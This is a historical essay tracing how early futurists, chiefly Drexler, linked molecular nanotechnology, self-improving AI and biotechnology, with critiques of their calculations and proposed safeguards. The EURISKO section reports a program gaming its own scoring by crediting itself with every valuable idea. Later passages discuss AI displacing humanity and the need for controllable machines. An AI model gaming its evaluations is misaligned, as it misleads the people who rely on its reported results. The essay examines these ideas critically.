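# Nanotechnology and AI as linked transformative technologies in early futurist thought

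## The separate ideas before 1981: tiny machines, self-copying machines, ultraintelligence and gene splicing

From the 1980s a small group of writers, most prominently the American engineer K. Eric Drexler, argued that people should think about three technologies together: molecular nanotechnology (building large, complex products by guiding molecules into chosen positions), artificial intelligence that designs better artificial intelligence, and biotechnology. The grouping matters because the forecast for each technology came to depend on the others, so a mistake about chemistry could lead to a mistake about computers. It also matters because later writers on the dangers of AI adopted it.

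Between 1948 and 1975, before these ideas were grouped together, mathematicians, physicists and biologists worked out how a machine could copy itself, what physics allows at the scale of atoms, why intelligent machines might design better ones, and how to splice genes. Most of them had other goals, and they said little about the connections between their ideas beyond passing remarks.

### Feynman's small machines

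On 29 December 1959, the Caltech physicist Richard Feynman gave an after-dinner talk to the American Physical Society, and Caltech's magazine printed it the following February as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960). He first discussed how small writing could be made. Fitting the 24 volumes of the Encyclopaedia Britannica on the head of a pin would mean shrinking the text 25,000 times, and each dot of a printed picture would still cover about 1,000 atoms. A code of metal spots, at roughly 100 atoms per bit, would fit all the books in the world (24 million volumes, or about 10^15 bits) into a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide. Living cells already store information at a similar scale, using about 50 atoms of DNA per bit. Cells also move around and manufacture things, and Feynman saw no reason why people could not build objects that did the same.

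Feynman proposed building small machines in stages. An operator moves a set of levers, and mechanical "hands" at one-quarter scale repeat the movement. The operator uses these hands to build quarter-size tools and another set of hands, a quarter the size of the first. Six such steps shrink everything by 4^6, or about 4,000 times. If each set of hands makes ten copies at every step, six steps also produce a million sets. The material costs almost nothing because volume falls with the cube of length. A billion lathes at 1/4,000 scale contain 10^9/4,000^3, or less than 2 percent, of the material in one ordinary lathe. Feynman therefore imagined "a billion tiny factories" all drilling and stamping at once. He expected errors to grow at each stage unless the builder stopped to make the tools accurate again. He also expected the attraction between molecules to outweigh gravity at small sizes, so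 that a nut would stick to its bolt instead of falling off.

Feynman asked only towards the end whether people could "arrange the atoms one by one the way we want them". He excluded arrangements that are chemically unstable and found nothing in the laws of physics against the rest. By his own figures, a car at 1/4,000 scale is a millimetre long, which is enormous beside an atom. He explained how the shrinking hands could make a very small lathe, but he named no tool for getting from there down to atoms. He also joked that by the time physicists could build molecules to order, chemists would already have learned to make anything.

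One passage of the talk already connects small machines with intelligent ones. Feynman thought that computers with millions of times as many elements "could make judgments" and could choose better methods of calculation than their programmers gave them. Such a computer built from 1959 parts might be the size of the Pentagon. It would need a huge power supply and would run slowly because signals cannot cross it faster than light, so the parts had to be smaller. Feynman did not suggest that these computers would then help to design the tiny machines.

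The audience seems not to have known what to make of Feynman's talk. *Richard Feynman, the futurists and the nanotechnology initiative* (Physics Today, 2010) repeats one guest's recollection that the physicists present feared the title meant there were plenty of lousy jobs in physics. *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology* (2008), by the anthropologist Christopher Toumey, examines the talk's influence. Scientific papers hardly cited it for twenty years, and citations rose sharply only in the early 1990s, after Drexler had made "nanotechnology" a familiar word. Several leading researchers told Toumey that they had not read the talk when they began their own work. Feynman's reputation as the field's founder thus comes largely from later writers.

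### Two meanings of "nanotechnology"

Norio Taniguchi, an engineer at Tokyo University of Science, used the word "nano-technology" at a conference in 1974 for very precise ways of working semiconductors, such as laying down thin films and milling surfaces with ion beams. Drexler, who did not know of Taniguchi's use, applied the word in a 1986 book instead to machines of molecular size that build things by putting molecules in place. Governments and laboratories later used it for nearly all research on structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), a field called nanoscale science in this report.

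Nanoscale materials and molecular nanotechnology differ more in method than in size. Manufacturers now make more than 5,000 tons of carbon nanotubes a year for uses such as sensors and coatings. Nanotubes are nanoscale products by any definition, but manufacturers grow them in bulk, and no machine sets the atoms in place. Their success is therefore weak evidence that molecular nanotechnology is near, and someone who thinks Drexler's machines are impossible can still accept that nanotubes work. In later disputes, both sides sometimes argued as if the shared word "nanotechnology" settled the matter.

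### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

An operator controlled all of Feynman's billion factories with levers, and the factories could not reproduce. The mathematician John von Neumann had dealt with the logic of reproduction a decade earlier, in lectures in 1948 and 1949. He started from the puzzle that animals and plants produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and over the course of evolution more complicated, while a machine tool is normally more complicated than the things it makes. This suggests that machines built by machines must get simpler with each generation.

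Von Neumann imagined a machine with three units and a tape, floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts such as girders, switches, muscles, and devices for joining and cutting.

- The constructor, A, takes a tape that carries a coded description of any machine and builds that machine from the loose parts.
- The copier, B, takes any tape and duplicates it.
- The controller, C, runs the copier and the constructor in turn, fastens the fresh tape to the newly built machine and cuts the pair loose.

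When the tape describes A + B + C, the copier duplicates the tape, the constructor builds a second A + B + C from the description, and the controller attaches the duplicate tape to it. The new machine is identical to the first and has its own description, so it can copy itself in turn.

The machine uses the description on its tape twice. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, identifies this double use as the step that avoids an infinite regress. If the tape had to describe the whole offspring, including the offspring's tape, it would have to contain a description of itself, and inside that a description of the description, without end. Von Neumann had a practical reason for using a description instead of having the machine inspect and copy its own body.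 The parts of a machine connect in every direction, so a copier would have trouble keeping track of which ones it had already done, while a tape is easy to copy because it is a line. Cells turned out to work the same way, translating their genes into proteins and separately copying the DNA.

If the tape also describes some extra device D, the machine makes D along with each copy of itself. *From Idea to Reality* points out that this turns a self-copier into a general-purpose factory. A random change in the tape's description of D passes to all later generations, so such machines could evolve. Von Neumann supposed there was a threshold of complexity, perhaps in the millions of parts, below which machines can make only simpler machines. Above it, each generation could surpass the last, a process he called "explosive".

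Von Neumann showed that self-copying involves no contradiction, which many people had doubted, but he did not show that anyone could build a replicator, a physical machine that copies itself. He left out fuel and repair. He also took the parts as given and did not ask how to make them from molecules, and he admitted that this threw away half of the problem, possibly the more important half. The one version he designed in detail existed only as a pattern on a grid of squares. A single machine with its tape needed about 200,000 squares, and nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995.

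### Good's intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, applied a similar idea to intelligence. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those could design better ones still, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that people would never have to invent anything again after the first such machine, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it.

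That assumes someone can build the first ultraintelligent machine. An engineer had objected on British television that a machine with human intelligence was pointless, since people can make human brains more cheaply by having children. Good replied that if a machine of ordinary ability were possible, one at double the cost would probably be ultraintelligent. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) had described the steps more fully. The builders would start with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they would build one to match a human baby, and for a few percent more, one to match a baby Newton. They would then educate this last machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. In 1962 Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978, but by 1965 he said only that it was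 more likely than not within the twentieth century.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers still treats Good's paragraph as the basic statement of the case. Its weak point is the word "unquestionably". A machine that can design a slightly better machine does not produce an explosion if each improvement is much harder to find than the one before, and Good gave no reason to think otherwise beyond his rough guesses about cost. The argument is also almost entirely about design. Somebody still has to build each new machine, and if building takes years, so does each round of improvement. Good said little about hardware, though he did remark that the machine would have to wait until others had "built small, conceivably using deoxyribonucleic acid (DNA)". He also turned to biology as a fallback. In his earlier essay, he hoped that if machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling,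 specially bred men and women of genius might find a way through it.

Good was both hopeful and worried about ultraintelligent machines, as later writers would be. His 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building one early. A few pages later, he allows that the machine might make the human race redundant, and says that its value to the world would be immense "although the sign is uncertain".

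He complained that hardly anyone outside science fiction discussed the subject. It was already an old one in fiction. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces fears of evolving machines back to 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler suggested in a New Zealand newspaper that people were creating their own successors. In John W. Campbell's story *The Last Evolution* (1932), intelligent machines design a better machine, which designs a better one, and so on until only the last of them is left on Earth.

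### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar meeting

Unlike the other ideas, gene splicing already worked. In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA out of one organism and join it to a carrier, usually a small ring of bacterial DNA or a virus, which took it into a bacterium. The bacterium then copied the foreign DNA along with its own and, in the right conditions, made the protein it encoded. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins, join amino acids into a chain in the order specified by a strand of genetic code. Every living cell therefore contained programmable machines a few tens of nanometres across, and people had begun to write programs for them. Drexler would start from this point when he argued for the assembler, a molecular machine that builds to order.

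The same work supplied a model of how scientists might handle a danger of their own making. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter calling for a pause in some of the experiments and for an international meeting. The meeting took place on 24–27 February 1975 at Pacific Grove, California (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*). Nobody had yet been harmed, but scientists feared that a bacterium with new genes might escape and spread disease or upset an ecosystem. The participants acknowledged that they could not estimate the odds.

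In its summary statement, the Asilomar Conference ended the pause for most experiments, with conditions. Containment should match the estimated risk, with four levels ranging from lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench to air locks, showers and filtered exhaust. Standards should start high and change as knowledge improved. The participants relied most on a biological barrier, using bacteria and carriers too weak to survive outside the laboratory, which they expected to improve safety "by many orders of magnitude". They said a few experiments should wait, including splicing DNA from highly dangerous germs, splicing genes for toxins, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

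The guidelines became the model for the rules of the US National Institutes of Health, according to *Asilomar Conference* (2018), an encyclopedia article that also calls the meeting's wider meaning controversial. The precedent has an obvious appeal for people worried about other self-copying things, and the circle around the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded in 1986, drew on it. But the conditions were favourable. The field was small, most of its leaders could fit into one conference centre, and the pause delayed their work by about seven months. They were also deciding how to continue work they wanted to do. The meeting is much weaker evidence that scientists would give up a line of research for good, or that competing companies and armies would wait for one another.

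### Limits to growth and settlements in space

Drexler came to these ideas from an argument about resources. In 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *The Limits to Growth*, which used a computer model of population, industry, food, raw materials and pollution to argue that growth on existing trends would reach the planet's limits within a hundred years, probably followed by a sudden decline. The Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed getting around those limits with large rotating settlements in orbit, built from lunar material and powered by sunlight, and he did engineering calculations to show that known physics allowed it. In 1975 enthusiasts founded the L5 Society to promote the plan, naming it after a point in the Moon's orbit where a settlement could keep its position with little fuel.

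Drexler, then an MIT student, worked with O'Neill and was active in the society. From that movement he took the habits of treating limits as engineering problems and of calculating what physical law permits, then publishing the design long before anyone could build it. That method is a respectable way to show that something is possible, but a poor way to find out when it will arrive. By the end of the 1970s he had turned from space to molecules. He came across Feynman's talk only in 1980, when he was already preparing his first paper on the subject, which started from proteins rather than from machine tools that make smaller ones.

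## Drexler's argument that molecular machines and automated design would speed each other, 1981 to 1986

In September 1981 the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published Drexler's first paper on molecular machines. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, argued that people who could design proteins could go on to build devices with every atom in a chosen place. AI did not come into it. Computers appeared in the paper only as tools for simulating proteins and as products that molecular machines might build. Five years later Drexler added automated design to the argument in a popular book, *Engines of Creation* (1986). Its reasoning runs roughly like this:

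1. Living cells contain programmable molecular machines, so such machines are possible.
2. People will learn to design new proteins, and will use protein machines to build assemblers out of tougher materials.
3. Assemblers will build more assemblers, and also nanocomputers, which are computers with parts of molecular size.
4. AI will take over engineering and supply the designs for assemblers to build.
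5. The same AI will run about a million times faster than a human brain once assemblers have built its hardware.
6. Technology will then leap forward until it reaches the limits set by physical law.

The last three steps form a loop in which machines and designers improve each other. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, linked the two technologies in his foreword to the book, imagining intelligent machines assembled from trillions of tiny processors. He also compared looking far ahead to building "a very tall and slender tower of reasoning" and praised Drexler for supporting each step in several ways, though the early steps have much stronger support than the later ones.

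### From cells to assemblers

Drexler thought that Feynman's route, from large machines down to small ones, would stall before reaching single atoms. He reasoned that ordinary manufacturing handles atoms in bulk, and that the graininess of matter causes defects in a small enough device. Cells already work at the molecular level, so he proposed to start there.

In his 1981 paper, Drexler matched the parts of a factory with parts of cells. Collagen serves as cable, the motor that spins a bacterium's tail turns a shaft, and some single chemical bonds can act as bearings. Enzymes hold and modify workpieces, and the genetic system stores the program. The first molecular machine can be assembled without another molecular machine. Biochemists had separated ribosomes into more than fifty pieces and mixed them in a test tube, where the pieces rejoined into working ribosomes because their surfaces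 fit each other.

Nobody could predict how a natural protein would fold from its sequence of amino acids, and some biochemists had despaired of designing new proteins soon. Drexler replied that design and prediction are different problems. Natural selection requires only that a protein folds correctly. Mutations accumulate until the folded shape is barely stable, and nothing in the process makes folding easy to predict. An engineer can choose sequences that fold more predictably. With 20 kinds of amino acid, a chain of 1,000 has 20^1000, or about 10^1300, possible sequences. Even if only one in 10^700 folded predictably, there would be about 10^600 to choose from.

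That calculation shows only that suitable sequences exist, since a random search would never find one at those odds. To find such sequences, Drexler relied on rules of thumb about where to put charged groups, oily groups and cross-links. By 1988 he could cite alpha-4, a small protein that the chemist William DeGrado and colleagues had designed from scratch. Alpha-4 took 22 kilocalories per mole to unfold, against 4 to 9 for natural proteins of similar size. Drexler was right that proteins could be designed before the prediction problem was solved, and he had said so when many specialists thought otherwise.

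Drexler next argued that designed proteins could lead to machines that handle molecules. Chemists mostly rely on heat to knock dissolved molecules together, so they have little control over where on a large molecule a reaction happens. A protein machine could hold two molecules in position and select a bond by its location alone. But proteins stop working when they dry out, freeze or cook, so Drexler wanted to use them only to build a second generation of machines from stiff, densely bonded material. These machines could work in a vacuum and use molecules too reactive to survive in water.

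In the book, Drexler called these second-generation machines assemblers and defined them as devices able to bond atoms together "in virtually any stable pattern", a few at a time, under program control. However, Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that the phrase "universal assembler" appears in the book only as a section heading, and that Drexler wrote that assemblers could not build everything that could exist.

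Drexler wrote in 1981 that anyone who rejected this argument had to believe that protein design would stay infeasible indefinitely, that proteins cannot form complex machines, or that protein machines cannot build the second generation. He also answered the objection that life would already use such machines if they were any good. He replied that the same reasoning would imply that wheels are useless and that nerves carry signals faster than wires. He argued that evolution can reach only what it can build up in small steps, and that a cell cannot stop working while it is rebuilt.

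Drexler called for the kind of confidence people would have in a clock made of zirconium. They would know that it would work without building one, because clocks and zirconium are both familiar. The comparison suits the early steps much better than the last, the assembler. A ribosome works in water and adds one kind of link to the end of a chain, but an assembler would have to add a chosen fragment at any chosen spot on a solid object. No cell does that, and Drexler admitted in the book that no cell makes diamond fibre. The evidence from biology therefore does not extend to the assembler, on which the rest of the book depends, and chemists later attacked this part of the argument.

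### Cell repair

Biotechnology showed that molecular machines work and offered a way to build new ones, and medicine was one of the main uses Drexler had in mind for the finished technology. His 1981 paper already discussed repairing frozen tissue. Ice crystals displace cell membranes, he wrote, but the two sides of a synapse have matching structures, so a machine that removed and recorded the tissue layer by layer could determine how everything had fitted together before freezing, then restore it piece by piece.

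*Engines of Creation* extends this to cell repair machines, devices the size of bacteria or viruses that would enter living cells and fix them. In *Cell Repair Machines II*, Drexler (1985) based his case for them on what cells and biologists already do. Structures move inside cells, so there is room for machinery to move. Biologists push needles into cells and operate on chromosomes, and the cells sometimes survive, so entering a cell need not kill it. Molecular machines can recognise other molecules, take them apart and put them together. He argued that these abilities, with a computer to direct the work, were all the essentials of cell repair. By his estimate, a nanocomputer a thousandth the volume of a typical cell could hold more information than the cell's DNA.

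The abilities are real, but a list of them omits the information the computer would need. A repair machine must tell damage from normal variation among billions of protein molecules, and change one part without disrupting the rest. Working out those instructions is an enormous research problem, so the medical promises depended on automated science as well as on assemblers.

Drexler presented these ideas in May 1985 at a life extension festival at Lake Tahoe, to people interested in cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival. In *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines*, Drexler (1985) told them he had begun by asking as an engineer what would be possible, rather than by wishing for endless healthy life and then looking for a technology to provide it. The order of topics in the 1981 paper fits that account, though the conclusion's appeal is a good reason to check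 the argument carefully.

### Thirty-six doublings in ten hours

Drexler made one short remark about replication in the 1981 paper. He wrote that molecular production could be fully automatic, so the labour cost of making things could approach zero, "including production of additional production equipment". He turned this into a calculation in chapter 4 of the book, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce.

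An assembler arm needs about a million atoms. A replicator needs several arms, a tape of instructions, a tape reader, machinery to process chemicals and a simple computer of about 100 million atoms. Together these parts come to less than 150 million atoms, but Drexler assumed a billion to be safe. He took the working speed from the fastest enzymes, which process nearly a million molecules a second. At a million atoms a second, a replicator of a billion atoms would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

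Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, enough for 36 rounds of copying at 1,000 seconds each. If every copy also copies itself, one replicator becomes 2^36, or 68,719,476,736. The table continues the calculation, assuming the replicators are made of carbon.

| Time | Doublings | Replicators | Total mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 36 | 69 billion | 1.4 milligrams |
| 14 hours 27 minutes | 52 | 4.5 × 10^15 | 90 grams |
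| 18 hours 20 minutes | 66 | 7.4 × 10^19 | 1.5 tonnes |
| 38 hours 20 minutes | 138 | 3.5 × 10^41 | more than the Earth |

The 69 billion machines would thus weigh 1.4 milligrams in total. Drexler gave similar figures for the later stages and added that the bottle of chemicals would run out long before then. A bottle with 90 grams of usable carbon would be empty after 52 doublings. From then on, growth would depend on how fast someone could deliver more chemicals, and the machines could not keep doubling every 17 minutes.

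Heat sets another limit. Suppose that placing each atom wastes one electron-volt, roughly a quarter of the energy of a bond between two carbon atoms. Half of all the copying happens in the last 17-minute round, so the 90-gram bottle would give off about 360 kilojoules in that time, enough to bring a litre of water to the boil. A bottle is easy to cool, but tonnes of replicators copying on the same schedule would need a cooling system like a power station's, and enough fuel to supply the energy lost as heat.

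The calculation also leaves out mistakes. At the error rate of the best DNA copying, one misplaced atom in 10^11, one replicator in a hundred would contain a fault. If one atom in a million were misplaced, every replicator would contain about a thousand faults. Drexler expected assemblers to check and correct their work as cells do, but the 1,000-second figure includes no separate time for inspection.

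His assumed speed is more questionable than the doubling. The ribosome is the closest thing in nature to an assembler, and in bacteria it adds about 20 amino acids a second, or a few hundred atoms. A single assembler working at that pace would need about a month to place a billion atoms. Bacteria still divide in about 20 minutes because tens of thousands of ribosomes work at once. Fast self-copying is therefore physically possible, at least in water and with soft materials.

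A replicator that floats in a prepared bath is also simpler than one that gets its fuel and materials from the natural environment. One design that Freitas and Merkle describe builds in a sealed vacuum inside itself and takes fuel and raw materials from a special liquid outside, so it stops when the liquid runs out. Most of the public alarm about gray goo, the imagined accident in which replicators consume the living world, concerned machines without that restriction. Drexler later gave up the floating replicator. In *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), the anniversary edition, he wrote that there is "simply no need to build tiny self-replicating machines", since a desktop factory would be simpler and more efficient. According to the Foresight Institute's *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, the early picture of swarms came from using biology as the model.

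### Designing before the tools exist

In chapter 3, Drexler explained how it was possible to forecast machines that nobody could yet build. He argued that nobody can predict new scientific knowledge, because predicting it would mean already having it, but that an engineer can use existing science to work out what future tools could make. His example was Leonardo da Vinci, who drew workable machines where he understood the parts, such as gears and pulleys, but failed at flight because he lacked the science.

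Drexler later called this method exploratory engineering. The designer chooses parts that are easy to analyse, even if they perform poorly, and leaves wide margins, so the result is a minimum rather than a forecast of what people will build. His mechanical nanocomputer, a typical example, would calculate by sliding rods a few atoms wide, a mechanical approach like that of Charles Babbage's nineteenth-century calculating engines. Mechanical signals travel about 100,000 times more slowly than electrical ones, but in so small a machine they would have only a millionth as far to go, so the delay would be about ten times shorter than in the electronic computers of 1986. Drexler expected electronic nanocomputers to be much faster still, but he chose the rods because he could calculate how they would behave.

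If such designs are reliable, engineers can start designing products before assemblers exist, an approach Drexler called design-ahead. Normally, engineers spend decades after a new tool arrives learning what to do with it. With design-ahead, detailed plans would be ready when the first assembler was, and products could follow almost at once. This is one of the main reasons he expected an abrupt change even without AI. Better computers would shorten the wait further by simulating molecular parts more accurately.

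It is hard to say how much time design-ahead would save. Engineers who cannot test a part will carry its errors into every design that uses it, though stiff materials make the job easier. The computer scientist Nick Szabo, in *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, thought that the diamond-like parts Drexler favoured were so simple to specify that software could handle most of the complexity of a replicator. If the main problem is instead whether a small replicator of that kind is possible at all, as Szabo suspected, faster design would not help much.

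### Automated engineering and EURISKO

*Engines of Creation* divides AI into two kinds. Social AI deals with people and would lead to machines that could pass for human in conversation. Technical AI deals with the physical world and leads to what Drexler called automated engineering, in which systems design and test hardware with little or no human help. His argument depends only on technical AI. A program might design an excellent engine without being able to hold a conversation, so the argument doesn't require settling whether machines could think like people.

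Drexler treated engineering as variation and selection, in which someone proposes designs, tests them and keeps the best. A computer can do that too if it can judge the results. His main evidence was EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University. EURISKO worked from heuristics, or rules of thumb, some of which suggested what to try while others proposed new rules or graded existing ones. It could therefore change its own methods, though on a much smaller scale than Good's ultraintelligent machine was supposed to.

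Lenat applied EURISKO to Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships under about 200 pages of rules. He gave it the rules, some starting heuristics and a program that simulated battles. EURISKO designed fleets all night and tested them against each other, and in the morning Lenat discarded the poor designs and gave the program some guidance. In 1981 he took the resulting fleet to the national tournament without having played the game. The other players laughed at the fleet, but it beat them. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and Lenat and EURISKO won again with a very different fleet. The organisers then said they would cancel the tournament if he entered and won a third time, so he did not enter. Lenat credited about 60 percent of the result to himself and 40 percent to the program.

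EURISKO's wins are still an impressive early case of a program finding designs that experienced people had missed. They were weak evidence that machines would soon take over engineering, and Drexler's own account of them contains most of the reasons. The rules of the game were complete, so a simulator could determine exactly which fleet would win. No such simulator exists for a new alloy or a new drug. Lenat was also involved every morning. One of EURISKO's rules reached the highest possible rating by listing itself as co-discoverer of every valuable idea, and Lenat had to add rules to remove others like it. Researchers still struggle with AI systems that learn to score well without doing the task.

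EURISKO had no successors of the kind Drexler expected. Lenat and John Seely Brown argued in 1984 that AM, the program Lenat wrote before EURISKO, owed much of its success in mathematics to a lucky fit between mathematics and the programming language AM used. That same year Lenat turned to Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. The systems that write software and prove theorems in 2026 come from a different line of research. They are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text and then on problems with checkable answers, and they have blurred Drexler's division because the same model talks to people and does technical work. Drexler was right that programs would do a large share of design, but EURISKO was a poor basis for predicting how or when. The procedure of generating many candidates and keeping the ones that pass a reliable test is still in use.

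Drexler thought known science was enough to project assemblers firmly, but that programming such AI systems was "beyond firm projection" because nobody knew what ideas it would need. Twenty years later, in the anniversary edition, he wrote that revolutionary advances in machine intelligence "continued to await new ideas". His fallback was to copy the brain. Molecular machines could map its structure, and engineers could build a faster device on the same plan without understanding how it thinks. Other writers soon supported this idea with estimates of the computing power needed.

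The fallback of copying a brain requires advanced molecular machines, so an AI made this way would arrive too late to help design the first assemblers and could speed up only later work. For AI to bring assemblers sooner, someone would have to solve the programming problem without copying a brain.

### The engineer in a block of sapphire

Drexler estimated how fast an AI might work by comparing brains with electronics. Nerve signals travel at less than 100 metres a second, and electronic signals about a million times faster. Synapses respond in thousandths of a second, while the fastest experimental switches of the time were about a hundred million times quicker. A device built like a brain but with molecular parts might fit into less than a cubic centimetre and run ten million times faster than a brain. Drexler settled on a factor of one million because he expected heat to be a problem.

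Drexler's conservative design is a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, full of circuit-lined channels. A pipe forces cooling water through them. The block draws 15 megawatts and does a year of an engineer's work every ten seconds.

The arithmetic holds up well:

- A brain uses roughly 15 watts, and a million times that is 15 megawatts.
- Ten seconds at a millionfold speed-up equals 10 million seconds of human thought, or about 2,780 hours. That is a year of eight-hour days with hardly a day off. In an hour the block would do about 360 such years of work.
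- Drexler had three tons of water a minute carry the heat away. Absorbing 15 megawatts would warm that flow by about 72 degrees Celsius, so water that went in at room temperature would come out close to boiling, as he said.
- In ten seconds the block uses 150 megajoules, or about 42 kilowatt-hours. He priced this at about a dollar, against tens of thousands of dollars for the engineer.

The physics is consistent, but the result depends on two assumptions. Multiplying the brain's power by a million assumes that each step of thought uses the same energy in the block as in the brain. If the circuits used a hundred times more, the block would need 1.5 gigawatts, more than most nuclear reactors supply, and a block the size of a coffee mug could not get rid of the heat. The calculation also assumes a program that can already do an engineer's job, and a millionfold speedup would not give that ability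 to a program that lacked it.

Engineers also spend part of the year waiting for parts, measurements and other people. Drexler imagined his block connected by optical fibre to simulators, other AI systems and assemblers that would build its designs for final tests, but his ten seconds did not include time for any of these. At the block's speed, a one-day test would be like a wait of about 2,700 years for a human engineer.

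### Whether experiments would slow everything down

Drexler anticipated this objection and gave three answers. First, much testing today is necessary only because materials are unpredictable. Nobody can calculate exactly how a new alloy will behave after ten million bends, since that depends on tiny cracks from manufacture. Assemblers would make objects to exact specifications, so designers could calculate more and test less. Second, small experiments are fast. An arm that moves a million times a second could do the ten million bends in ten seconds, and assemblers could build the apparatus in minutes. Third, it would be easy to run a million experiments at once.

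In the later book *Unbounding the Future*, Drexler and his co-authors compared fields by how long it takes to try an idea. The chapter *The Spiral of Capability*, from the Foresight Institute, contrasts spaceflight, where a test can take years or decades, with software, where it can take minutes. They expected molecular work to be reasonably fast even with the first crude manipulators, because single chemical steps take seconds.

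These answers are good for a world that already has assemblers, but without assemblers, slow experiments would limit the gains from faster thinking. Suppose thinking takes nine-tenths of a project's time and experiments take the rest. If only thinking becomes a million times faster, the project finishes only about ten times sooner. If experiments also become a thousand times faster, it finishes about 10,000 times sooner. The stunning speeds in the book therefore require both technologies.

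But the first assemblers have to be built in ordinary laboratories, where experiments run at their usual pace. If each step takes a few seconds, the work would be slow. Even at one atom a second, a billion-atom replicator would take about 32 years to build. Early builders would surely use larger pieces and make smaller things, but they would still be working more like spacecraft engineers than like programmers. Drexler's answer explains why progress might be very fast after the breakthrough, but it gives little reason to think the breakthrough is close.

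Even then, some tests will not get any shorter. A million parallel trials can explore a million designs, but they cannot show in a week whether a treatment is safe over thirty years, because patients still age at the normal rate. This matters most for cell repair and other technologies that must work inside people or ecosystems. It matters much less for a computer or an aircraft part, so a leap in technology would probably be uneven.

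Drexler expected many fields to advance within a short time to the limits set by natural law and then stop, since no design can make a material stronger than its bonds or send a signal faster than light. His chapter on the limits to growth applies the same reasoning to expansion into space, arguing that a population that keeps doubling must eventually outgrow the room settlers could reach even at the speed of light. Drexler had joined the space movement as a student to escape limits, but he came to think that some of them were final. He also thought automated engineers could map the limits in advance, possibly including those of weapons, by exploring "the limits of the possible at a million times human speed". He worried most about the speed of the final advances, because a country that reached the limits even slightly ahead of the others might have weapons they could not counter.

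## Dangers, safeguards and the founding of the Foresight Institute, 1986 to 1991

Chapters 11 to 14 of *Engines of Creation* cover what could go wrong and what people should do before the first assembler exists. One of several dangers Drexler described was a country with a slight lead in weapons. He treated replicators and AI as one class of danger. Both could improve much faster than living things, a laboratory could hide either, and research leads up to both in small, useful steps. He also argued that, unlike bombs, which can only destroy, molecular machines and AI could spy on a population and govern it.

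### Gray goo, displacement and states that need no people

The danger that became famous was an accident involving artificial "bacteria" that, as Drexler imagined them, could eat almost anything, spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. He wrote that people who knew the subject already called this the gray goo problem. The replicators did not have to be gray or gooey, but the name was a reminder that they could outcompete every living thing and still be less interesting than a weed. Writers had worried about runaway machines in every decade since the 1910s, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, but Drexler was the first to discuss safeguards for molecular ones.

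Drexler did not think gray goo, the accidental spread of runaway replicators, would be hard to prevent. A simple replicator would have no intelligence, and nobody would design it to escape. He suggested giving each one a counter that stops it after a fixed number of copies, or making it depend on a synthetic "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. Spare copies of its instructions would let it correct mutations. Any mutation that slipped through would probably break it, just as random changes break most computer programs. He considered theft and deliberate misuse "a different and greater problem", since the opponents would be intelligent. Even so, gray goo dominated the discussion. The Foresight Institute later said the idea had turned many scientists against Drexler's proposals, because they did not want to be blamed for a danger they considered impossible.

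Replicators and AI systems could displace living things without any accident. Drexler expected early assembler-built replicators to beat the most advanced organisms because they would have better parts, just as the first transistor computers soon beat the best vacuum-tube computers. He applied the same reasoning to minds, arguing that if machines improve faster than people do, AI systems could eventually manoeuvre people out of existence, even if nobody intends it. The comparison is weaker for minds, because a replicator can compete with a plant simply by using its sunlight, while an AI system competes with people only if it has goals of its own or works for someone who has no use for people.

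Drexler's third danger was a state of that kind. Rulers have always needed people to grow food, make goods and fight, so even brutal governments have had a reason to keep most of their subjects alive. Assemblers could make the goods and AI could do the skilled work, and a state with both could discard its people. Drexler pointed out that totalitarian governments had killed their citizens by the millions even while they still needed workers. The argument doesn't require machines that rebel, or even machines much smarter than people. Its weak point is the assumption that people are safe only while they are useful. Democracies support millions of retired people who do no paid work, so the argument is much stronger for dictatorships, which were the governments Drexler had in mind.

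### Limited assemblers and sealed laboratories

Drexler's safeguards all had to address a period when dangerous replicators would be possible but defences against them would not be ready. A dangerous replicator would be much easier to design than a defence against it, just as a bacterium is much simpler than an immune system. Any good defence would also need assemblers to build it. Drexler called whoever built the first assemblers the "leading force" and asked how it could get through this period.

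Drexler's first suggestion was to give people most of what they wanted from assemblers without giving them assemblers they could program. Limited assemblers would make only particular products, such as houses or computers, and would copy themselves a fixed number of times or not at all. Cheap goods would reduce the motive to steal unrestricted assemblers or develop them independently. Drexler and his co-authors kept the idea in their 1991 book *Unbounding the Future*. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* describes that version, in which regulators would inspect experimental devices and approve those that passed as products anyone could have cheaply.

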